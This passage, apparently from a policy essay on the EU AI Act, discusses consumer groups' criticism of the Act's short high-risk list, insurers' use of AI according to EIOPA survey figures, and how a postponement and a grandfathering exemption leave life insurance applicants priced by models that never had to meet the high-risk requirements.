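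BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argued during the negotiations that the Act's list of high-risk uses was too short and that consumers needed rights they could enforce themselves. Insurance is evidence for the first complaint, because the Act's duties leave out the side of the industry that uses AI more. In a survey EIOPA published in 2024, half of non-life insurers already used AI, compared with 24% of life insurers.

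The postponement satisfied neither side. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed the requirements without fixing this. For applicants, the exemption for models already in use makes the delay matter more. Someone who applies for life insurance in 2030 could still be priced by a model from 2027 that never had to meet the high-risk requirements.
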